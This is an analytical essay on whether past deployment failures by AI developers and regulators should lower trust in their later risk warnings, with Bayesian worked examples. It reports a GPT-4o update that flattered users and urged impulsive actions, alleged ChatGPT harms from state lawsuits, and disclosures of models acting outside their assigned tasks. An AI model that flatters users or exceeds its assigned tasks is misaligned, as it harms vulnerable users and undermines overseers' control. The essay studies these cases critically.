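# How past deployment failures affect the credibility of later AI risk warnings

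## Why does the public have to take someone's word about AI risk?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the government agencies that oversee them make public claims about how safe or dangerous AI systems are. Few people can test those claims, so most judge them at least partly by what the company or agency said about earlier systems and what happened once people used them. That record includes deployment failures, which are faults that come to light after a system is released to users. Researchers can use philosophy and probability theory to work out how much such failures should lower belief in later claims, and psychology and history to study how much they actually do, which may differ.

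On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran its chatbot, ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and releasing a product to that many people implies that it is fit to use. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had started flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions, which the company recognised as a possible danger to mental health.

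On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on "superintelligence", AI that far exceeds human ability, in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that pursues exactly the aims its makers intended, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. A company that had released a faulty product as fit for use was now warning that a later one might be dangerous. People who remember the update have to decide whether it is a reason to doubt the warning.

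### Relying on someone else's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. Epistemic dependence means having to rely on another person's word because one cannot gather or assess the evidence oneself. In the nuclear case, the layperson has evidence about the engineer instead of evidence about the reactor. In Hardwig's formula, B (the layperson) has good reasons to believe that A (the engineer) has good reasons to believe the claim.

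The mildest reason B has to rely on A is a lack of time. B may also lack the training to carry out the inquiry, be unable to judge whether A did it well, or be unable to follow A's explanation at all. AI adds an obstacle mostly missing from Hardwig's examples. A determined layperson could in principle study for a physics degree, but no degree gives access to a model that a company keeps on its own computers. The superintelligence in the 2026 warning also does not exist yet, so even A is extrapolating about it.

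Hardwig concludes that it is often more rational to defer to experts than to judge for oneself, though many people resist this. He regards Kant's maxim to think for oneself as a romantic ideal. Someone who insisted on working everything out personally would have crude, untested beliefs on nearly every subject, and would be wrong more often than the experts. A patient who asks a second doctor about the first is no more independent, because the patient now relies on both. Experts also have to rely on others outside their own specialism, and sometimes within it. Hardwig reproduces the first page of a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was obtained.

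Hardwig accepts that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer when the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues, or won't admit a mistake for fear of losing standing. He adds that such objections seem to carry more weight when they come from a layperson than from a fellow expert. A fellow expert can ignore the speaker's motives and test the argument, while a layperson has little besides the speaker to go on. An AI researcher who reads a company's safety report can therefore set the company's history aside to some extent, but a ChatGPT user mostly can't.

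Hardwig goes too far when he describes rational deference as "passively and uncritically accepting" what experts say. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, objects that an expert may be more likely than a layperson to be right, yet not likely enough to deserve belief. His example is an English murder case, R v Dallagher, in which a self-described specialist in ear prints told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that a mark on the victim's window came from the defendant's ear. He knew more about ear prints than the jurors did, but the technique was too primitive to support that confidence, and prosecutors dropped the charges after the DNA in the mark proved not to be the defendant's. Ward thinks jurors should treat expert testimony as one more piece of evidence, whose strength depends on what they know about the expert. According to Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*,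 recent philosophy has also moved toward treating a reliable person's statement as evidence that it is true.

If belief comes in degrees, a bad record can reduce trust in a source without ending it. Discounting a source's claim means giving it less weight than before, not believing the opposite. An expert's bad record also doesn't make a layperson's own guess any better, so there is some limit to how far distrust can reasonably go.

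### Choosing whom to believe

What a layperson needs, then, is something that sets the weight. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use when two supposed experts disagree:

- The arguments the experts give. The novice usually cannot check the premises, but may notice that one side always has a reply and the other never does. A polished speaker can fake this.
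- Agreement from other experts. It counts only if they are at least partly independent. If a second expert would echo the first 80 percent of the time whether or not the claim is true, the echo adds nothing.
- Appraisals by people who know the field, including the degrees and accreditations they award.
- Interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of the studies that nonprofit organisations had sponsored and in only 5 percent of those that drug companies had.
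- The experts' past track records, meaning their earlier claims set beside what then happened.

Goldman thinks track record may be the best of the five, because a statement that a layperson can't check today may become checkable later. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000 ordinary people could only guess whether it would happen, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone who keeps making such statements and keeps being right must have some way of knowing that other people lack, and a novice can work that out without learning any astronomy.

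The public has trouble judging AI companies' warnings about risk because the arguments are technical, many of the people who could assess them work for the company or a rival, and all the companies have money at stake. The companies' past releases and the results are at least partly public, so people can use that record to help decide whether to believe a warning.

Goldman's argument is harder to apply to safety claims. It is most convincing for questions with many possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient, because nobody gets those right repeatedly by luck. "This system is safe enough to use" is a yes-or-no claim. A company that said it of every product would be right most of the time if most products were harmless, and its record would not show whether it could spot the harmful ones. Goldman also concedes that novices only occasionally have a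 record to consult. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how a witness's earlier opinions turned out.

### Can a layperson read a record?

Philosophers disagree about whether ordinary people can judge experts. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, holds that it is easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web. She argues that a layperson can tell from outward signs whether speakers have the relevant expertise, report their beliefs honestly, and answer objections from other experts. Degrees, publications and prizes indicate expertise, while conflicts of interest or a history of misleading statements count against honesty. As an example of failing to answer objections, Anderson imagines a denier of evolution who says that there are no transitional fossils, listens to a palaeontologist list the fossils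 that lead up to modern whales, and then repeats the claim unchanged. Even someone who knows no biology can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist.

She tries the method on climate change, using only the first few results of a simple Google search and the prominent links from them. She finds a survey of the scientific literature in which 75 percent of papers endorsed or assumed that humans are changing the climate, and none rejected it.

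In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen is much less hopeful about fields he calls cognitive islands, where only an expert can tell who the experts are. He thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples. Elijah Millgram, a philosopher whose work Nguyen draws on, applies much of this to every academic discipline. For example, a dean who has to approve a new professor in an unfamiliar field can only ask the department. Millgram also suspects that the mortgage crash happened partly because outsiders found high-end finance so hard to check. Worsnip spells out the reasoning behind this pessimism. To check an expert's past answers, people need an independent way of knowing the right answers, and anyone who had that would have little need of the expert.

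Even if Anderson's method is sound, it gives laypeople little help with AI risk. She advises them to look for a consensus among trustworthy experts and to suspend judgment if there is none. There is no consensus on the dangers of advanced AI comparable to the one on climate change. She also counts it against speakers if they profit from being believed, or if they publicise ideas before making the case to other experts. A company's blog post about its own future products is open to suspicion on both grounds. A reader who notices this has reason to be cautious, but still does not know whether the company's warning is true.

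Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects more generally that people on all sides of a dispute already use tests like Goldman's and Anderson's, but respect the credentials that come from institutions they already trust. The tests extend trust that people already have and rarely create it in someone who doesn't know whom to believe. He adds that when a track record is clear enough for a novice to read, the dispute tends not to last.

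I̶f̶ this is right, it still leaves room for the kind of record that deployment failures create.

Nguyen contrasts cognitive islands with fields whose results anyone can see. He trusts aeronautical engineers without understanding them because planes rarely crash. He trusts nuclear engineers because reactors work, and this leads him to trust the particle physicists they rely on. Levy gives the example of ChatGPT. Someone with no idea how it works can tell when it has broken down, because it produces nonsense or nothing at all. Failure is even easier to recognize when a manufacturer recalls a car or a software company withdraws an update, because the company has conceded that something went wrong, but few expert claims are as easy to check.

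Recalls give outsiders a lopsided view, because they reveal that a failure happened but not why, or how many bad releases the company stopped in time. Some faults are also hard for the people they affect to notice. For example, a person whom a chatbot is flattering may be slower than others to recognize it.

Warnings are also hard to judge once people have acted on them. Suppose a company warns of a danger, delays a model to improve its safeguards, and nothing bad follows. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the precaution worked or whether there was never any danger. Levy's discussion of car mechanics points to the same problem. If new brake pads work, that is good evidence that the mechanic can fit them but poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing.

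### Reassurances, warnings and promises

How readable a record is therefore depends on the kind of claim, and AI companies and regulators make at least three kinds.

- A reassurance is a claim that a system is safe enough to use. A company can make it outright or imply it by releasing the system. The error that belongs to it is the missed harm: the source said that the system was safe, or gave no warning, and harm followed.
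- A warning is a claim that a system is, or may become, dangerous. Its error is the false alarm, where the source warned and the danger was not there. False alarms are hard to establish, since a warning that something may happen survives its not happening.
- A promise is a public undertaking to act in a certain way, such as to test a model or pause its development. Its error is simply that the source breaks it.

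Even promises, which look like the easiest of these to check, are hard for the public to verify. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes two measures that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, announced on the day of OpenAI's post. Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next system, and from then on it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The periods are specific, but the waiting happens inside the company, so the public still depends on Anthropic or an inspector to learn whether it waited.

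A single failure can also fall under more than one heading. The GPT-4o update was a failed reassurance, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that it also went against the company's Model Spec. That document publicly describes how OpenAI's models should behave and has a section on avoiding sycophancy. On that view, the release came close to a broken promise. Calling every stated aim a promise seems a stretch, since a company can sincerely try to meet an aim and fail, but users who had read the document had some reason to expect better behavior from the model.

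### Competence, honesty and care

The reason for a failure matters too, and Anderson's questions about a speaker suggest three kinds. In a failure of competence, the source lacked the skill or knowledge to get the answer right. In a failure of honesty, it said something it did not believe or left out something important. In a failure of care, it could have found the right answer but didn't look properly or dismissed objections.

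When a company withdraws a model, a layperson may not be able to tell whether the company could not control what its training produced or could have caught the problem but did not check. Adler told Fortune that it was concerning for OpenAI to have deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. His description fits both explanations equally well.

Yet dishonesty, carelessness and incompetence affect the credibility of a source's later statements differently. Dishonesty has the broadest effect, because a company that lied about one product to protect its sales gives people a reason to doubt anything else it says that serves its interests. Carelessness undermines reassurances and promises, because both depend on the source doing what it says it does. Incompetence also weakens reassurances, since a company that could not predict the effects of its own update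 is poorly placed to vouch for its next model. But Altman and Brockman warned that people may be unable to control what they build, and the failed update is, if anything, a small piece of evidence for that.

Missed harms count against a source's later reassurances, since a source that has called faulty systems safe may be doing so again. It is much less clear that they count against its later warnings. A source that has missed many harms has warned too rarely, so when it does warn, the danger might have to be unusually obvious, much as patients take notice when a habitually cheerful doctor looks worried. But the source may have missed those harms because it cannot tell dangerous systems from safe ones, in which case its warnings are worth no more than its reassurances. A list of missed harms is not enough to determine which explanation is right, because it leaves out how often the source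 warns when nothing is wrong.

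## What is on the record of AI developers and regulators?

Missed harms are much easier to find than false alarms, because they leave behind injured people, lawsuits and official reviews.

### Missed harms

OpenAI tested the flattering GPT-4o update before releasing it, and most of the results were good. The company says it ran automated tests on tasks such as maths and coding, and separate safety tests that looked mainly for direct harm a malicious user could do with the model. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to notice things the scores might not show. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of ordinary users to see how they reacted.

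Those users liked the model, but some staff testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the numbers over the testers' impression, which it later described as the wrong call. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, even though people at the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes to the training combined badly. In one stage of training, the model learns to give more of the kinds of answer that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings were also one of the A/B test's measures, so the test was poorly suited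 to catching a model that had learned to please users.

This account makes it a little easier to tell incompetence from carelessness. OpenAI had no test for the fault, but its own experts had hinted at it and the company overrode them. OpenAI admitted this within days of withdrawing the update, and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour would block future launches even when the user data looked good. The admission deserves some credit, though outsiders can't easily check whether it is complete.

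In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). Eight more states filed separate suits on October 14. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others, according to *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Fortune, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tests ChatGPT adequately.

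In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. All the incidents in the October suits may have happened before then, but Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

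These are allegations, so they don't yet belong on OpenAI's record as established failures. If the states prove that OpenAI hid its own staff's warnings, that dishonesty should damage the credibility of the company's later claims much more than the flattering update did. The damage need not extend to warnings about AI. Idaho's suit accuses OpenAI of deceiving people about ChatGPT's safety, but it also lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the results of the company's recklessness.

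Public agencies also vouch for faulty systems. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process benefit claims and detect fraud. Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency soon proclaimed it a huge success, delivered on time and under budget. The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold. The penalty was four times the amount of the alleged fraud, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds. The agency's takings rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year.

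The agency counted the rise in fraud findings as an achievement, but a system that accused innocent people would have produced the same rise. Lawyers for the unemployed noticed that appeals had risen sharply and that many of the accusations were failing. According to Charette, the agency kept defending MiDAS despite internal warnings until public and political pressure became too strong. In August 2015 it stopped letting the system decide fraud cases.

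The best-known estimate of its error rate is 93 percent, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That figure covers only the 22,427 cases the state had reviewed by then, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The final figures appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

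| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier batch, reported in December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review: MiDAS decided alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review: MiDAS flagged the case, then an investigator handled it | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final review: all cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

According to the agency, most of the people whose cases it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. MiDAS therefore often flagged payments that were improper but mislabelled them as fraud. Some of the people accused lost their homes or went bankrupt. The agency apologised in 2017 but kept fighting a class action over the damage. A court approved a $20 million settlement only in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

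MiDAS is weak evidence about how today's AI companies behave. But it does show that a public body can be as reluctant as a company to give up a system that brings in money, which is relevant when a government vouches for its own technology.

### What Cruise left out

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, to charge for rides in San Francisco at any time of day. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) found that Cruise had submitted a complete passenger safety plan that "reasonably addresses its expanded service". The commissioners had not established that the cars were safer than human drivers. Commissioner John Reynolds said "we do not yet have the data" for that comparison when the CPUC (2023) announced the decision. Many people probably still took the approval to mean that the cars were safe.

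On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise staff met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also had to license the cars. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and they didn't mention that it had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency. A Cruise spokesperson told Vice that the company had played the full video several times. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and found that the company had misrepresented their safety. Within days,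 Cruise grounded its entire driverless fleet to "earn public trust", according to Hull and Welch's *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (2023).

Cruise later admitted that it had given a false report to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees tried to play a recording that included the dragging on a video call the morning after the crash. Technical trouble stopped that part from playing, and their spoken summary left it out. The written report the company filed that afternoon also omitted the dragging, though it was supposed to cover what happened after the crash. Employees gave the regulator the full video the same day, but the company never corrected the report, even when it filed another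 one ten days after the accident. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Cruise left the worst part of the crash out of its accident report, and that omission hurts its credibility more than the crash does. Engineers can fix a car's failure to detect a person beneath it. But the omission gives regulators a reason to doubt that Cruise's next report is complete, even if it concerns a different car or a different fault.

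Incomplete reporting by a company also makes regulators' reassurances less reliable. Officials who license driverless cars can demand more evidence than the public can, but they still depend on the company to tell them what its cars did. The DMV got the full story because another agency happened to know more. Official approval based on a company's reports adds little independent evidence that a system is safe.

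### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

People who think AI companies exaggerate dangers often cite GPT-2, a text generator and early relative of the models behind ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would publish only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications". *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) suggested that people might use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI called the limited release an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

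Many researchers in the field disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported the next day that they were saying the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. The February version was 8 percent of the size of the full one, according to MIT Technology Review, and larger versions followed in May and August. In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that misuse of the latest version or a research partner's findings could change that plan. It released the full model in November and reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

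OpenAI's partners had found some grounds for concern about GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, and tested this with four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's writing was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next largest, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

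"False alarm" is a harsh description of this. OpenAI warned that people could misuse GPT-2, and the Middlebury researchers showed that they could. OpenAI did not predict a disaster, so critics who remember it as saying that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release are judging a stronger claim than the one it made. But when OpenAI broke with the field's habit of sharing models, it implied that the danger was large enough to justify doing so, and its own findings nine months later gave little sign of such a danger.

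Its more general warning, that language models would make it cheaper to produce fake and abusive text, has held up better. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, credits OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) with publishing regular reports on how it disrupts malicious uses of its systems. The existence of these reports indicates that people do misuse the models.

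### Have other AI warnings failed?

Sceptics make a similar complaint about warnings of catastrophe. At the DealBook Summit in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems and the world did not end. The investor Sarah Guo told the same panel that people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world.

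Guo's historical argument is shaky. Victorian doctors worried that the speed and shaking of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s worried that overhead electric wires would kill people, and the wires sometimes did. These were fears of local harm, so they are poor evidence that people routinely mistake new technology for the apocalypse.

Roose's complaint is harder to dismiss, but it needs examples. A warning is a false alarm only if it said that a particular system, or AI by a particular date, would cause a catastrophe that then didn't happen. The most famous warnings of 2023 contain no such prediction. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear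 war. In Time magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, called for training to stop worldwide. None of them gave a date. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that year that AI would be smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, but nobody can say he was wrong until 2043.

It is usually unfair to treat a call for regulation as a prediction that disaster will follow without it, as critics sometimes do, since people can want a precaution without expecting a disaster soon. But a badly placed threshold can be a sign of poor judgment. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, proposed strict controls on a class of models that it thought could threaten humanity's existence if they were seriously misaligned. The class started at models trained with 10²³ operations. By one estimate, Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could already download, was above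 that threshold. The Future Society hadn't said that Llama 2 would cause a catastrophe, but the fact that it didn't is a small reason to doubt the group's judgment about which models are dangerous.

The people issuing warnings have few failed predictions, but that doesn't give them a good track record, either. Goldman's test needs claims that laypeople can eventually check, and they may never be able to check a warning with no date. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects catastrophe. He may be right that nobody can know, but his refusal leaves outsiders very little to check. Events have partly borne out one undated warning, that developers might lose control of their own systems. Disclosures in July 2026 revealed that models had acted outside their assigned tasks, according to Fortune's report on the state lawsuits.

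### Weakened promises

That same month, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The institute's panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, including a survey that five of them answered. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, but the institute urged it to reverse the change to its pledge, which it had made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments.

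Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the panel members share its concerns, so the institute isn't a neutral observer. Mistral, a French company with a failing grade, objected in the article that the method penalises developers who let anyone download and adapt their models. The article includes no response from the four companies that had weakened their pledges.

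Weakening a promise is different from breaking it. A company that announces in advance that it will no longer pause at a certain threshold hasn't deceived anyone about what it will do there. It may also have a decent reason, since pausing alone could let a less careful rival take the lead. But a pledge to pause is useful mainly because it is supposed to hold when pausing would hurt the company. If the company can rewrite the pledge as that moment approaches, the pledge is evidence of what the company intends now, but rather weak evidence of what it will do later.

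Other signs also suggest that AI companies' commitments are easy to revise. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four companies used to ban military uses of their AI and reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026. The heads of several companies have recently endorsed the option of a pause, but only if the leading developers in several countries, including the United States and China, all stop at once, on identical terms that outsiders can verify.

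In November 2026, Amodei announced two waiting periods. Anthropic had recently loosened an earlier commitment, so it is reasonable to wonder whether these will last. But a fixed delay of six weeks or 14 days is much harder to reinterpret than a pledge to stop when a model becomes too dangerous.

### What the record leaves out

Most of these cases became public because something went wrong. When a model works as intended, journalists have little to report and prosecutors have nothing to investigate, so the public hears about failures without learning how many releases there were in total. Without that total, the public can't calculate a failure rate, and a company with three bad releases out of five looks the same as one with three out of five hundred.

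OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but that isn't enough to calculate how often its updates go wrong. OpenAI had expected the April update, which did go wrong, to be fairly subtle, so it may not be among the five, and the company doesn't give a total for smaller updates. It also doesn't reveal how many updates its own tests stopped, which would be the best evidence that the tests work. Reynolds had the same problem with driverless cars. To judge from a list of Cruise's accidents whether its cars were more dangerous than human drivers, he also needed to know how far the cars had driven and how often people crash over the same distance on similar streets.

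MiDAS is unusual because the state reviewed nearly all the decisions. Without that review, most of the errors would probably have stayed hidden, since only 4,955 cases had gone through appeals, while in 62,784 the accused person never appealed. A source with few recorded failures may be reliable, or few people may have the means to challenge it. The fall from 93 percent to 70 percent also shows how much a failure rate can depend on which cases someone chooses to check.

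Precautions can also make it hard to tell whether a warning was right. Programmers spent more than a decade fixing software that stored years as two digits and might have misread the year 2000. When January 1, 2000 passed quietly, many people decided that concern about the "Y2K bug" had been an overreaction. The repairs were at least part of the reason so little went wrong, but no one could tell how large a part from the quiet result alone.

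GPT-2 is slightly easier to judge because OpenAI eventually let anyone download the full model. While OpenAI was withholding it, a lack of misuse could mean either that the precaution was working or that there was little misuse to prevent. After the release, withholding could no longer explain a lack of misuse. The delay might still have helped, since OpenAI had intended it to give people time to prepare, and it published a detection tool that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text in the company's own tests.

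The best way to tell a successful precaution from a needless one is to compare people who took it with people who didn't. Other developers had released larger language models while OpenAI was still holding GPT-2 back, so researchers could have looked for misuse of those models. A staged release also allows this comparison if the developer monitors how people use the first version and publishes what it finds, even when it finds nothing.

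## How much should a past failure lower belief in the next claim?

If we knew how often a source misses real dangers and how often it warns of imaginary ones, we could calculate how much to believe its next claim using Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Nobody has those rates for OpenAI or for any regulator, so a worked example has to invent them. The example is still useful because it shows which facts about a failure matter, and that the number of failures is not the most important one.

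### What a warning is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 new AI systems are dangerous. Someone who knows only this should think any one of them is 10 percent likely to be dangerous. For each system, a company either warns that it is dangerous or reassures people that it is safe. For simplicity, silence counts as reassurance.

Suppose a company assesses 1,000 systems, 100 of which are dangerous. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous systems it fails to warn about, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless systems it does warn about. If both rates are 10 percent, the company warns about 90 of the dangerous systems and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Half of its 180 warnings are right, so a warning should raise belief that a system is dangerous from 10 percent to 50 percent. The company says the other 820 systems are safe, but 10 of them are dangerous, so a reassurance should lower that belief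 from 10 percent to 1.2 percent.

Half of the company's warnings are wrong, despite its low error rates, because harmless systems are nine times as common as dangerous ones. The company therefore has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch a real danger.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A 10 percent chance of danger is odds of 1 to 9, and each kind of claim multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the claim is if the danger is real than if it is not:

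- A warning multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − m) / f. Here that is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, so odds of 1 to 9 become even.
- A reassurance multiplies them by m / (1 − f). Here that is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, so the odds fall to 1 to 81.

Now suppose that several harms come to light and show that the company's miss rate is 60 percent, while its false-alarm rate is still 10 percent. It warns about only 40 of the dangerous systems, along with the same 90 harmless ones, so a warning raises belief in danger to 31 percent instead of 50. A reassurance lowers that belief only to 6.9 percent, so the company's reassurances have lost most of their value. Ignoring the company altogether would be an overreaction, because a warning still triples the estimated probability of danger.

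False alarms have the opposite effect. If the company still misses only 10 percent of dangers but warns about half of the harmless systems, a warning raises belief that a system is dangerous to only 17 percent. A reassurance lowers it to 2.2 percent, so reassurances remain nearly as informative as before.

### Why did the company miss them?

That example assumed that the missed harms were unrelated to the false-alarm rate, but the two are often related. A company that misses dangers because it is reluctant to warn probably raises few false alarms, while one that cannot tell dangerous systems from safe ones may raise many.

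| Source | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Belief in danger after a warning | Belief in danger after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 10% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Misses harms, false alarms unchanged | 60% | 10% | 31% | 6.9% |
| Misses harms because it is reluctant to warn | 60% | 2% | 69% | 6.4% |
| Misses harms because it cannot tell | 60% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Raises false alarms | 10% | 50% | 17% | 2.2% |

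Three of these sources miss the same share of dangerous systems, but a warning should leave people 10, 31 or 69 percent confident that a system is dangerous, depending on which of the three gave it. The reluctant source warns about 40 dangerous systems and only 18 harmless ones, so its warnings deserve more belief than the trusted source's. The source that cannot tell dangerous systems from harmless ones warns about 40 percent of each, so neither its warnings nor its reassurances should change anyone's belief.

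Political scientists have made a similar argument about advisers. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, argues that a leader can learn more from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation than from a neutral adviser. An obvious example is a hawk who advises against a war.

But reluctance to warn makes a source's warnings more credible only if it prevents enough false alarms. The reluctant source catches 40 percent of dangers, compared with 90 percent for the trusted one, so its false-alarm rate must be below about 4.4 percent for its warnings to be more credible. If a reluctant company misses most dangers and still raises a false alarm about one harmless system in twenty, its warnings are less credible than before.

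Reassurances, unlike warnings, lose most of their value under every explanation of the missed harms. Belief in danger stays between 6.4 and 10 percent after the company says all is well. A layperson who cannot find out why a company failed can therefore still be fairly confident in discounting its next reassurance.

Real cases are harder to classify. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update, which suggests poor evidence, but it also overrode testers who thought the model felt slightly off, which suggests a high bar for acting on concerns. Cruise's employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian and left this out of their report, so poor evidence did not cause that failure. If Cruise had later warned that one of its own cars was dangerous, and had nothing to gain from the warning, regulators could reasonably have believed it while still doubting the company's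 reassurances.

Someone who thinks it equally likely that the company is reluctant and that it cannot tell should put the chance that a warning is correct at 17 percent, not at the roughly 40 percent that comes from averaging 69 and 10. Hearing a warning is evidence that the company cannot tell and warns indiscriminately, because over 1,000 systems such a company would issue 400 warnings and a reluctant one would issue 58. Even a 10 percent suspicion that the company cannot tell reduces the proper belief from 69 percent to 43.

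Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a person who is told how reliable a source is but only partly trusts that description. Under their assumptions, the person should treat the source as a mixture of the source as described and some alternative, weighted by their trust in the description. A message that would be very surprising from the source as described shifts weight to the alternative. Their example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money. The request is so improbable that the recipient starts to suspect a scam instead of wondering what the acquaintance needs.

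Two people can therefore hear the same warning and rationally reach very different conclusions. If both start at 10 percent, but one thinks the company is reluctant to warn and the other thinks it cannot tell whether the danger is real, they finish at 69 and 10 percent respectively. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (Henderson and Gebharter) uses a Bayesian model to show that differing views of a source's reliability can drive people apart in this way, even when their opinions about the disputed claim don't affect how they read the evidence.

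A failure may also be evidence about the technology. If a run of missed harms shows that dangerous systems are more common than people thought, the starting probability of danger should rise too. Suppose it doubles to 20 percent, while the company's miss rate rises to 60 percent and its false-alarm rate stays at 10 percent. Of 1,000 systems, 200 are now dangerous, and the company warns about 80 of those and 80 harmless ones. A warning then leaves belief at 50 percent, the same as when people trusted the company, because the higher starting probability offsets the higher miss rate. A reassurance leaves belief at 14 percent, above the original starting probability of 10 percent, because both changes make a system the company calls safe more likely to be dangerous.

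### Estimating a miss rate from a few cases

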